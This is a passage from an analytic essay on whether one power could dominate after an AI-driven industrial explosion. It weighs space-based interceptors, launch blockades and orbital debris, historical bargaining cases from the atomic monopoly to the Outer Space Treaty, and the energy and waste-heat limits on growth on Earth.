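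Congress gave the interceptor programme $5.6 billion in July 2025. By August 2026, Golden Dome had committed 90% of its funding (Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026)). In November it was still running on money it had committed earlier (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026)).

Future funding is less certain. The administration wanted to fund much of the next stage through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party pass budget measures in the Senate without the other party's votes. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that a Republican-led Senate committee thinks this reliance "threatens" the programme. The draft bill, which is not yet law, would provide $9.4 billion in ordinary annual funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's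 summary, *Defense, 2027*.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows what the finished system would look like. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a defence that met all the aims of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's estimate is $185 billion over ten years. In September he described the more modest priorities of stopping an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The first stage would integrate existing equipment by 2028, and the second would add new technology by 2035.

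Stein and colleagues think that space-based interceptors are a poor investment. The United States would need several thousand to counter the missiles in China's silos under the most generous assumptions, and tens of thousands under more realistic ones. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation today, has about 10,500 satellites. About a fifth of the interceptors would fall out of orbit or fail each year and need replacing. They assume a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, though they call it unlikely. The navy's SM-3 Block IIA, a missile that destroys warheads in space, costs $27 million to $30 million, although that includes the rocket that carries its interceptor up. Cheaper launches on Starship would not lower the price of the interceptors themselves.

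These objections are strong against a shield that must stop China's whole missile force, but much weaker against a blockade. An American constellation too small to protect Chicago from Chinese missiles might be large enough to stop Chinese space launches.

### Resistance and nuclear deterrence

According to the podcast's summary, rivals might fight back with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Stein and colleagues add anti-satellite missiles, explosive satellites and nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials say Russia has a programme to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit. The FPRI report also cites a 1990 study from an American weapons laboratory, which found that small ground-launched missiles had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors. The missiles that China and Russia have tested probably cost much more than the small missiles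 in that study.

A country with 99% of launch capacity could replace lost satellites far faster than anyone else, as long as its launch sites survived. But those sites are as visible and fragile as its rivals', so a war over access to orbit might leave no country able to launch.

The larger danger is nuclear war. A country that shot down a nuclear power's rockets would have to believe that the victim either would not fight over them or could not fight effectively.

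The first belief has some basis. China would be unlikely to invite its own destruction over an uncrewed cargo rocket, and the United States could stop one rocket at a time without ever escalating further. In 1962 the American navy blockaded Cuba, and Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back. But Khrushchev also won concessions, including a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Permanent exclusion from the rest of the Solar System would be a much greater loss than losing a base in Cuba, and a Chinese government that understood this might take greater risks to prevent it.

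Interceptors matter most to the second belief. A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack could still help a country that struck first, because the fewer missiles are launched together, the fewer interceptors are needed to stop them. China's densest silo field has 110 silos, and by the formula, stopping missiles launched together from all of them would take nearly 30,000 interceptors. If an American first strike destroyed 100 of the missiles, stopping the remaining ten would take fewer than 3,000.

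China and Russia could do a good deal to counter these interceptors. Cutting a missile's burn time from 190 seconds to 100 would require five times as many interceptors, and one physicist estimated in 1990 that such a missile would need to weigh only 5% more. They could also build more missiles, or give each warhead its own small engine so that one hit no longer destroyed several. Stein and colleagues consider these responses fairly harmless. They worry more about nuclear weapons in orbit and attacks on satellites, which would make any crisis more dangerous.

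Control of orbit probably would not free a country from nuclear threats by itself, but it might when combined with other advances, such as better ways of finding submarines. According to the podcast's summary, Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

### Closing space with debris

A country might instead try to fill low orbit with so much debris that nobody else could get through. Moorhouse's note, which Forethought calls rough, estimates how much this would take. It treats low orbit as a shell between 250 and 1,250 kilometres up, with debris spread evenly through it. The expected number of fatal collisions for a departing rocket is

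E = nσvT

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is its speed relative to the fragments, and T is the time it spends in the shell. The chance of getting through is e⁻ᴱ, where E is the average number of fatal collisions per launch, so 37% of rockets would still escape if E were 1.

A satellite stays in this zone for years, but a departing rocket crosses it in about 500 seconds. Moorhouse estimates the current danger to rockets using the rate at which debris disables satellites. For a rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres, the risk is about 0.0000005 per launch, or one lost rocket in two million launches.

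Debris can also multiply on its own through Kessler syndrome, a runaway process in which fragments from satellite collisions hit other satellites. Moorhouse thinks this is more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion, if operators keep breaking disposal rules and nobody gets much better at avoiding or removing debris. In a pessimistic case, a departing rocket faces 500,000 times today's danger. E rises to 0.25, about 78% of rockets get through, and each successful launch costs around 28% more. A typical satellite in low orbit would face fatal collisions at a rate of about 100 a year. Low orbit would become almost unusable for satellites, but most rockets could still pass through it.

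Debris released deliberately could do more. Suppose a country released pellets a millimetre wide, and any one of them could destroy a rocket. E would then reach 10 with nearly 60,000 tonnes of pellets, and a rival would need about 15,000 attempts for an even chance of one success. The note's figure of 6,000 tonnes comes from an error in converting kilograms to tonnes, which also makes its cost estimates too low. The pellets would fill some 400 Starships and cost about $60 billion to launch at the note's price of $1,000 a kilogram. They would weigh four times as much as everything people now have in orbit.

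The correction strengthens Moorhouse's conclusion that debris could raise the cost of leaving Earth but is unlikely to prevent it. The amount of debris needed might also be 10 to 1,000 times larger, since many impacts are survivable and no one could grind all of it to the ideal size. Rockets could carry shields with a thin outer sheet that shatters fast particles and a second wall that absorbs the spray. The smallest fragments soon fall back to Earth, so the country would have to keep launching more, and it could hardly do any of this in secret.

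Moorhouse worries most about a country that sends self-sufficient machines to the Moon or beyond and then closes the route behind them. Rivals could attack its launch sites or rush their own machines through before the route closed. The rivals' machines would only need to delay that country's machines, not build an industry. Moorhouse also asks why a country strong enough to defeat everyone who objected would not simply take control on Earth instead. This is a good argument for the Earth-first view.

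Releasing the debris from a base on the Moon would be safer for the attacker, but lunar dust thrown towards Earth would not settle into low orbit unless something slowed it. Braking in the atmosphere would take three to six months, and most of the dust would probably be lost. Spacecraft could carry the debris and brake with engines, but their capacity would then limit the attack, just as rocket capacity would limit one launched from Earth.

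Debris also destroys the satellites of the country that releases it. Without satellites to detect missile launches, governments might be more tempted to strike first, and they would lose one of the best ways to verify arms treaties. Interceptors are more useful than debris for blocking launches because their owner can choose which rockets to stop.

### A lead in orbit against a lead on Earth

In the Forethought podcast, Parrack and Davidson also ask whether American strength in space could compensate if an industrial explosion put China ahead on Earth. A launch lead would not last long by itself. If the United States had 99 times China's launch capacity, China would need between six and seven doublings to catch up. That would take about 13 months if Chinese capacity doubled every two months while American capacity stood still.

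A blockade could stop China from using that capacity, but it would not slow the factories behind it, which need almost nothing from orbit. The richer China became, the more easily it could attack interceptors from the ground. If it eventually won a decisive advantage on Earth, it could take the American launch sites. Control of orbit could therefore protect the American position only while the United States remained safe at home, most likely behind its own nuclear weapons.

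The United States could use the delay to start building in space. The podcast's summary mentions access to scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failures, and experience with space robots as benefits of going first. Machines that used material from the Moon or asteroids would also need fewer launches. Owning space industry would turn a lead in rockets into a lasting advantage. If growth on Earth slowed before China could break the blockade, the United States might come out ahead.

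Control of launch may keep the negotiation window open when different countries lead on Earth and in orbit. In the earlier example of two powers dividing space, the bargaining range was 18 points when the favourite had a 90% chance of winning. If China were that favourite, and American control of orbit reduced its chance to 60%, the range would widen to 48 points. China would have more reason to insure itself against losing, and the United States would have something to offer, such as guaranteed access to orbit in return for limits on Chinese weapons. According to the podcast's summary, launch dominance could shape a "grand bargain" between the two countries even if they never raced into space.

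A promise of access would be hard to trust while the interceptors stayed in orbit. But unlike most weapons, interceptors disappear unless they are continually replaced. If the United States agreed to stop replacing them, about a fifth of the constellation would disappear each year, and China could watch for replacement launches. The United States could still break its promise, but rebuilding the constellation would take many launches that everyone could see.

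If the United States instead leads both on Earth and in orbit, it could close the window before it had a decisive advantage on Earth, provided it could enforce a blockade without starting a nuclear war. If Parrack is right that it would hold back, other countries could keep launching and would still have time to negotiate. But each would know that its launches depended on American permission, which a later president might withdraw.

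## The case that a dominant power would still negotiate

A power that could stop everyone else from launching into space might still prefer to let them. Strong countries often make agreements with much weaker ones, and some people expect the same of a country with overwhelming power. They think its rivals would get worse terms but could still bargain.

Proponents give four reasons why a dominant power would still negotiate. Restraint may win cooperation with less effort than force. Space is so large that the dominant power could grant others a share and lose almost nothing. Any such power depends on factions, firms and allies who must agree to what it does. Some rulers and publics also want to share. No state has ever had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, so we can test these reasons only against historical cases of smaller leads.

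### Restraint after victory

In *After Victory*, a study of how winners rebuild order after major wars, Ikenberry (2000) says a winning state has three choices. It can dominate the other states, abandon them to their disputes, or try to build an order they accept. To build such an order, it must persuade them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It does this by joining institutions that limit its own power, and in return the others agree to rules that favour it. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint.

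A dominant power gains from negotiating because force is expensive and power tends to fade. Rules that others accept need less enforcement and may remain in place after the dominant power loses its lead. Weaker states also benefit, since the rules limit what they can lose, much as a constitution protects a party that has lost an election.

Ikenberry's best example is the period from 1944 to 1951, when the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and an alliance with Japan. Britain had tried something similar in 1815, but a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly because the autocratic governments involved could not make binding commitments.

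Ikenberry also expects a wider gap in power to make such deals easier, because a stronger winner has more to offer in exchange for lasting rules and weaker states want protection more. In the square-root example, by contrast, the bargaining range shrank to nothing as one side became certain to win. The results differ because the winner in that example takes its prize without spending any resources and keeps it, while Ikenberry's winner has to keep control of people who can resist and expects to grow weaker.

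If ruling other countries by force would use 10% of a leader's resources, the leader would do better to grant them any share below 10% in return for willing cooperation. If robots did the policing and used only 0.1% of its resources, the most it would grant for this reason would also fall to 0.1%. A leader that expected its lead to last forever would also have no need to make concessions as protection against its own decline.

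Critics have questioned how far the theory reaches. Roland (2003) notes in a review that Ikenberry concentrates on "non-predator" states, which leaves out the rulers most likely to take everything. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, calls the book a "hugely successful first step" but doubts that institutions bind strong states as Ikenberry claims. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) revisits the argument in light of the United States' 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Security Council had not authorized. Ikenberry also thinks democracies are better than other states at binding themselves, so his theory gives little reason to expect a dominant dictatorship to negotiate.

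### The American atomic monopoly

The United States offered to give up the atomic bomb while it was the only country that had one, between its first test in July 1945 and the Soviet Union's in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace changes in the US offer to put atomic energy under international control. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, written largely by consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own all the world's uranium and other fissionable raw materials and run every activity with a military use. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in stages, though the report did not say when it would stop making bombs.

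The consultants wanted to spread the authority's plants across many countries in a "strategic balance". If the agreement collapsed, each side would have some of the plants on its own territory, so the plan in effect included a fallback position for the Soviet Union.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The earlier report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to an official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no country could veto in the Security Council. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet raw materials, which would let the United States learn Soviet secrets while giving up little, and then walk away. Henry Wallace, the Secretary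 of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both at once.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that all atomic bombs be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the proposals.

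The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. Inspectors might find targets for an American attack, and foreigners travelling freely could weaken the regime. One Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice. Stalin had also launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In late 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspections, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, cautions that his approval does not mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

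The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union, though some prominent people wanted it to. Generals including Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. The United States held back partly because the public was tired of war and some officials thought a surprise attack would betray American principles.

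But the United States was also too weak. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and it did not know where to find many of its targets. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe and hold it for at least a year. So the American lead was probably not decisive. To impose a world order, as Bostrom suggests it might have done, the United States would have needed more bombs, better intelligence and a public willing to fight again.

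The American monopoly on the atomic bomb cannot show how a country with a truly decisive advantage would behave, because two officials who supported a deal doubted that the American lead was lasting or useful. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, and he later drafted a plan for giving up the bomb. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, adopted a version of that plan only after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked the uranium and skill to catch up soon, and he opposed international control. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. A country whose lead really was lasting and useful might have few people like Bush and Byrnes in its government.

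Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country can retaliate after any attack, additional nuclear weapons bring it much less strategic value. They see no obvious point at which this would happen with AI, so a leader in AI would have more reason to keep developing it.

### A signed bargain that the strong rewrote

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea opened for signature in 1982 after nine years of negotiation. It made the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the revenue. Many countries want a similar arrangement for space.

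The United States refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention. *The Law of the Sea Convention and U.S. Policy* (Browne, 2006), a briefing for Congress, lists the Reagan administration's objections. The administration objected that rich countries would have too little influence in the seabed authority, and that three-quarters of the parties could amend the seabed rules without American consent. It also objected that mining companies would have to hand over technology, and that limits on seabed production would protect mines on land.

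By 1994 the convention had 61 ratifications, enough to take effect. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the signing by the European Community* (1994), all but those of Iceland, Malta and the former Yugoslavia came from developing countries. The countries most able to pay for seabed mining had not ratified the convention.

The majority gave way, and on 28 July 1994 the General Assembly voted 121 to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt an agreement that overrides the convention wherever the two conflict. The agreement guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined, and gave industrialized countries enough votes to block decisions. It also removed compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, and halved the $500,000 application fee. Browne attributes the change partly to the growing acceptance of free markets,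 so American pressure was not the only cause.

The United States signed the new agreement the next day, but the Senate has never approved it. The American government is now licensing seabed mining under its own law. In 2026 it certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, its first certification under that law since President Trump took office, and conservation groups sued (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). American claim areas now rival the authority's licences in size (The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*). The authority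 postponed its mining rules again in July (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*).

The United States stayed out of the deal on deep seabed mining, got the terms changed, and then stayed out of the revised deal too. Yet it has long accepted the navigation rules in the same treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, as law. Wider territorial waters could have closed more than 135 straits to free passage, and the United States agreed to a 12-mile limit only on condition that its ships and submarines could still pass through. Coastal states could interfere with American ships in those straits, but on the deep seabed they had little to withhold except their legal approval.

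This is discouraging for countries that hope to share in the asteroids without being able to reach them. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States was never strong enough to ignore everyone, and nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

### The race to the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty is a more hopeful case. President Johnson called for a treaty in May 1966, and both superpowers submitted drafts on 16 June. The Soviet Union had made the first soft landing on the Moon that February, and an American probe had landed two weeks before the drafts. Neither government could be sure whose astronauts would reach the Moon first.

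The United States and the Soviet Union both made concessions to reach the Outer Space Treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States agreed to cover all of space, as the Soviet Union wanted. The Soviet Union wanted any country that let one power build satellite-tracking stations to offer the other the same rights, but it settled for a promise to consider such requests. The United States wanted access to lunar bases at any time but accepted a rule requiring advance notice. In earlier talks, the Soviet Union had dropped its demands to ban spy satellites and keep private companies out of space. Under the treaty, both countries gave up territorial claims, military bases on the Moon, and nuclear weapons in orbit.

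Uncertainty about who would reach the Moon first probably helped. Each side gave up the chance to claim the Moon and in return no longer had to fear that the other would claim it, which is the insurance argument in its simplest form. But the Soviet Union had already accepted the rule against such claims while it was ahead in the race. In December 1961, eight months after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, the General Assembly declared that no state could appropriate celestial bodies.

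It may matter more that the Outer Space Treaty required its parties to give up little. Nobody had a use for lunar territory, and bombs in orbit were less accurate and harder to control than missiles on the ground. The Soviet Union also kept testing a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit. In November 1967 the American government said this did not break the treaty.

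The United States kept its promise not to claim the Moon after winning the race there. When American astronauts planted a flag in 1969, Congress declared that it was not a territorial claim. However, the Soviet Union could still have retaliated against a breach, and claiming the Moon would have earned the United States nothing. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to go further by placing lunar resources under an international regime, but neither superpower joined. Agreement may have been harder because the likely winners and losers were easier to see. But the Soviet Union had never landed anyone on the Moon and still refused to join, which suggests there were other causes too.

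### Factions, firms and allies

A dominant country's leaders also have to bargain at home, but the atomic and seabed cases suggest that this does not make them more moderate. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and Baruch then toughened the offer, partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush both asked the Senate to approve the law of the sea package. A Senate committee backed it in 2004, but the full Senate did not take it up.

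Domestic opposition can restrain aggression too. American voters wanted their soldiers home in 1945, which made a preventive war much harder. Allies can also object, especially if the dominant power needs their bases or factories.

Divided government tends to preserve the status quo. If other countries can already launch freely, deadlock in Washington protects them because the government can't agree to stop them. But if American companies are already taking the best asteroids while a treaty waits in the Senate, deadlock favours the companies.

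These checks last only as long as leaders need other people. AI could remove a ruler's need for firms and foreign allies by producing what they supply, just as it could remove a coup leader's need for soldiers and officials.

### How little generosity would cost

A ruler who needed nobody might still give something away. Suppose one ruler controls all the Sun's energy and cares slightly about everyone else. As in the square-root example, the ruler values a share at its square root. If the others receive a share x, the ruler's total satisfaction is

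√(1 − x) + w√x

The ruler's best choice is x = w²/(1 + w²), where w is the weight it gives to other people's share compared with its own.

| Weight on everyone else | Share of the Sun's output they receive | Compared with all the energy people used in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | about 1% | about 200 billion times |
| 1/100 | about 0.01% | about 2 billion times |
| 1/1,000 | about 0.0001% | about 20 million times |

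Even in the last row, each of eight billion people would have more than 40 gigawatts, about the output of 40 large nuclear reactors, so a ruler would not have to be especially kind to make everyone else extraordinarily rich.

A ruler who valued every unit of energy equally, perhaps to fill as many star systems as possible with a favoured religion, would give nothing unless w were greater than one. If the ruler were vindictive, w would be negative.

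A large gift could also be dangerous to the giver. A millionth of the Sun's output is thousands of times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and whoever controlled it could build formidable weapons. A cautious ruler might provide food, houses and energy for ordinary use but keep control of the collectors, which would leave the others rich but unable to protect what they had.

A dominant power might also share space resources because of its public's values. Zaidi and Dafoe report that public attitudes helped avert a preventive war in the late 1940s, but that support for one grew appreciably after 1950. A share of space that depended on public opinion would be vulnerable to similar shifts.

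### Gifts and bargains

People who hold the Earth-first view can accept that a dominant power might be generous. They reply that concessions made at one party's discretion are gifts, which the giver can take back. If the weaker side has to accept whatever it gets, the negotiation window has closed, even if diplomats still meet and sign treaties.

A concession is a bargain rather than a gift if the stronger side would lose something by taking it back. In a bargain, the weaker side controls something the stronger side wants or fears, and can withhold or use it if the stronger side cheats. Signing an agreement doesn't by itself give the weaker side this leverage.

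When one party to an agreement becomes much stronger, the agreement can come to depend on that party's goodwill. In 1868, after Lakota fighters had made the army's forts along a route to the Montana goldfields too hard to hold, the United States agreed to abandon the forts and reserve the Black Hills for the Sioux. Under the treaty, any later sale needed the consent of three-quarters of adult Sioux men. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. By 1877 the army was the stronger side, and Congress took the hills with the signatures of only about a tenth of the men. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

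A dominant power could break a space treaty if it later wanted the asteroids it had promised to others. Because of this commitment problem, the weaker side might do better with a smaller share that came with independent launch sites, a secure deterrent or joint control of the AI systems that enforce the treaty. The nuclear plants that Oppenheimer's group wanted to spread around the world would have offered some such protection. Baruch's plan would have exposed the weaker side first, through an early survey of Soviet resources.

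A gift from a dominant ruler can be secure. A ruler who distrusted their successors might build AI systems to protect other people's shares and give nobody the power to recall those systems. If the systems worked, the recipients might be safer than under most treaties. But they would depend on the ruler wanting to do this, and they could not insist on better terms.

The historical cases are weakest as guides to a world in which AI removes the need for other people's labour and consent. In 1945 the United States needed European and Japanese workers, allied troops, overseas bases, and its own soldiers and taxpayers. Those people had leverage because they could refuse to work, fight or pay. The exchange of restraint for consent that Ikenberry describes depends on that leverage. If machines could do the work, win the wars and police the losers, a selfish ruler would give up no more for people's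 consent than it would cost to run the machines instead.

Weaker countries could bargain only with any nuclear weapons that the dominant power had not yet neutralized and with things a machine cannot supply, such as other people's freely given approval. Some rulers might concede a lot for that approval, but a country could not know in advance whether it would face such a ruler.

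## How far growth on Earth can go before industry leaves it

The Earth-first view holds only if output on Earth can grow enough for one power's lead to become decisive. If the planet can support only a few more doublings of output, the leader may reach that limit while its rivals can still resist, and the contest will continue in space. If it can support many more, the contest could be over before anyone builds a factory on an asteroid. Davidson guessed that Earth could support plenty of further growth. The limits on sunlight, land, metals and waste heat provide a rough check on that guess.

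### Sunlight, land and metals

People now use about 20 terawatts of power, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. That is roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that people could use a hundred times as much by capturing the light that falls on less than 2% of "oceans or deserts".

The 2% figure is enough only if it covers oceans and deserts together and the collectors turn all the light into power. Covering 2% of deserts alone would provide far too little area, and real solar panels waste most of the light.

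Fossil fuels could not support such growth for long. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but their effect on the climate would limit their use. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system for an economy run by robots. Machines would unroll panels of plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, and staple them to the ground. At a sunny site, the panels would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night.

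Panels like these on all the world's land would produce about 6,000 terawatts, 300 times what people use today. A hundredfold rise in energy use would take a third of the land, or about a seventh of the oceans if the panels could float and worked equally well there. A somewhat smaller area might be enough, because much of today's energy is fuel burned in engines and power stations that lose more than half of it as heat.

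By Binder's figures, a system producing 100 terawatts would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, though seawater could supply the iodine and other panel designs might avoid caesium. The same figures imply that the world's known copper resources would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, a little under a hundredfold rise, since the system needs 884 million tonnes of copper at 1,000 terawatts and those resources are 1,500 million tonnes. This limit is earlier than the one Binder gives, which is that copper would become a problem only after panels covered most of the land.

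Shortages of this kind rarely stop an industry. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and MacAskill and Moorhouse found hardly any cases where people used up all the available reserves of a valuable mineral. Mining is only about 1% of output, so Binder expects even large increases in its cost to slow growth very little.

### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today's 20 terawatts comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. A hundredfold rise from fusion or fission would bring this to about 4 watts per square metre, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would eventually warm the planet by around 3°C. Waste heat does not accumulate as carbon dioxide does, so the planet would cool if the power stations closed.

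Hein and Rudelle (2020) argue in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* that the warming caused by energy use itself, as distinct from greenhouse warming, puts an upper limit on the world economy even if carbon emissions end. At ordinary growth rates that limit is distant. If energy use keeps growing about tenfold per century, as Energy Central projects, a hundredfold rise will take two hundred years. The same rise would take less than seven years if energy use doubled every year.

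Solar power adds little heat at sea, because dark water would have absorbed most of the light anyway. It adds more in deserts, where the ground is brighter. If sand reflects 30% of the light and a panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs an extra 20%. At Binder's sunny site, which receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, that is 40 watts per square metre. The panel delivers the same amount of power, so a solar farm in the desert could warm the planet about as much as a fusion plant with the same output.

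A determined government could exceed the heat limit for a while. It could offset 4 watts per square metre by reflecting less than 2% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs, perhaps with particles in the upper atmosphere. Or it could accept the warming, especially if most of the people harmed lived in other countries.

Much larger increases in energy use would change the planet drastically. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider fusion plants that produce half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, more than 4,000 times present energy use. Earth would warm by tens of degrees. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models planets where energy use keeps growing exponentially. In its model, rising temperatures first harm living things and eventually remove liquid water.

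Energy use on Earth therefore seems able to grow about a hundredfold, or a few hundredfold under a ruler willing to cover most of the land or cool the planet artificially. That is two to two and a half orders of magnitude, compared with about nine more in the rest of the Solar System.

### Whether a decisive lead fits on Earth

In Davidson's model, a leader with 60% of world output must grow 18-fold to outproduce everyone else 10 to 1, and 196-fold to reach 99 to 1. A leader with 70% needs only 73.5-fold growth to reach 99 to 1.

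These figures describe the leader's growth, but the heat limit depends on the whole world's energy use. The leader starts with only part of world output and the others grow more slowly, so the world total rises by a smaller factor. The table shows that factor and the waste heat that would result if energy use grew in proportion to output and all the energy came from fusion or fission.

| Leader's starting share | World growth by 10 to 1 | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | World growth by 99 to 1 | Waste heat (watts per square metre) |
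|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 248-fold | 10 | 2,470-fold | 99 |
| 60% | 12-fold | 0.5 | 119-fold | 4.8 |
| 70% | 5-fold | 0.2 | 52-fold | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.1-fold | 0.04 | 11-fold | 0.4 |

A country that starts with 70% can reach 99 to 1 well before heat becomes a serious problem. One that starts with 60% can easily reach 10 to 1, but it reaches 99 to 1 at about the point where heat does become a serious problem. An alliance with a bare majority cannot reach 99 to 1 on Earth, because the world would by then be using power equal to more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The alliance would have to move much of its industry into space before it could dominate.

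If growth accelerated more slowly, a leader would have less room to pull ahead on Earth. Suppose growth rates rose only with the square root of output. A leader starting with 60% of world output would then outproduce the rest of the world 10 to 1 after the world economy had grown about 61-fold. Reaching 99 to 1 would take roughly 960-fold growth, which is more than can happen on Earth before industry leaves it.

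On the other hand, output can rise faster than energy use. More efficient smelting would help little, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum of energy, and according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Using less material saves much more energy. A solar farm today takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it, mostly because its owners want it to last for decades. Binder's flimsy version, with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take about ten days and last a year.

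If similar redesigns halved the energy needed for each unit of output, a leader with 60% would reach 99 to 1 when the world was using about 60 times as much energy as it does today. Better AI models and weapon designs may matter more to rivals than steel, and might need little extra energy. A leader that disarmed its rivals with a new weapon would not have to come near the heat limit.

### How fast the room could run out

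Binder's estimate of growth after AGI starts with American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, while most estimates treat labour and machinery as two totals measured in money. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and military planners later used them to study how fast industry could mobilize for war. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can expand if it reinvests everything it makes.

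Binder finds that output could double about once a year if robots and computer chips replaced workers and production methods stayed as they were in 2017. The doubling time would be closer to two years without fossil fuels, and it would be 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output.

Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that total output would take about five years to double if 13% of it, roughly the share that now goes into physical capital, went into automated industry, and about twelve years if only 0.1% did.

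Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* also suggests that growth will start slowly. Robot production now doubles about every three years, and it can't grow faster until new factories are built. Existing suppliers of precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, could supply enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, which is 30 times current output but tiny next to the human workforce.

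Once robots were plentiful, growth could be faster than these tables imply. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder estimates doubling times of four to eight months without any new technology. Robots need no offices or driver's cabs. Managers could run every plant as well as the best ones, and builders could make cheaper machines that wore out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. If labour were almost free, industry could also benefit from returning to older methods that used less machinery. A steel mill from 1947, for example, needed less machinery than a modern one but many more workers. Binder is confident about the savings from removing human workplaces and less sure of the others.

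A reader with an engineering background suggested making everything a fifth of its normal size, because many machines work faster when they are smaller, and calculated a doubling time of about five weeks. The reader conceded that ovens and electric motors do not benefit in the same way.

Binder's thin-film solar system could double in ten days to a month, even allowing for the factories and transport needed to build it. The whole economy may not be able to grow that fast, because chips and robots require much longer supply chains. Binder leaves open how much these would slow growth. The design also relies on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, with the fastest growth coming from machines that build things atom by atom.

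The next table shows how long the growth in the previous table would take after the slow start, assuming a constant doubling time for the world economy.

| Doubling time | 12-fold (60% leader reaches 10 to 1) | 52-fold (70% leader reaches 99 to 1) | 100-fold (heat becomes serious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7.2 years | 11.4 years | 13.3 years |
| 1 year | 3.6 years | 5.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 6 months | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
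| 1 month | 3.6 months | 5.7 months | 6.6 months |

If the first doubling takes five years and later ones take a year each, a leader with a 70% share would reach 99% about ten years after AGI.

### How fast industry could grow in space

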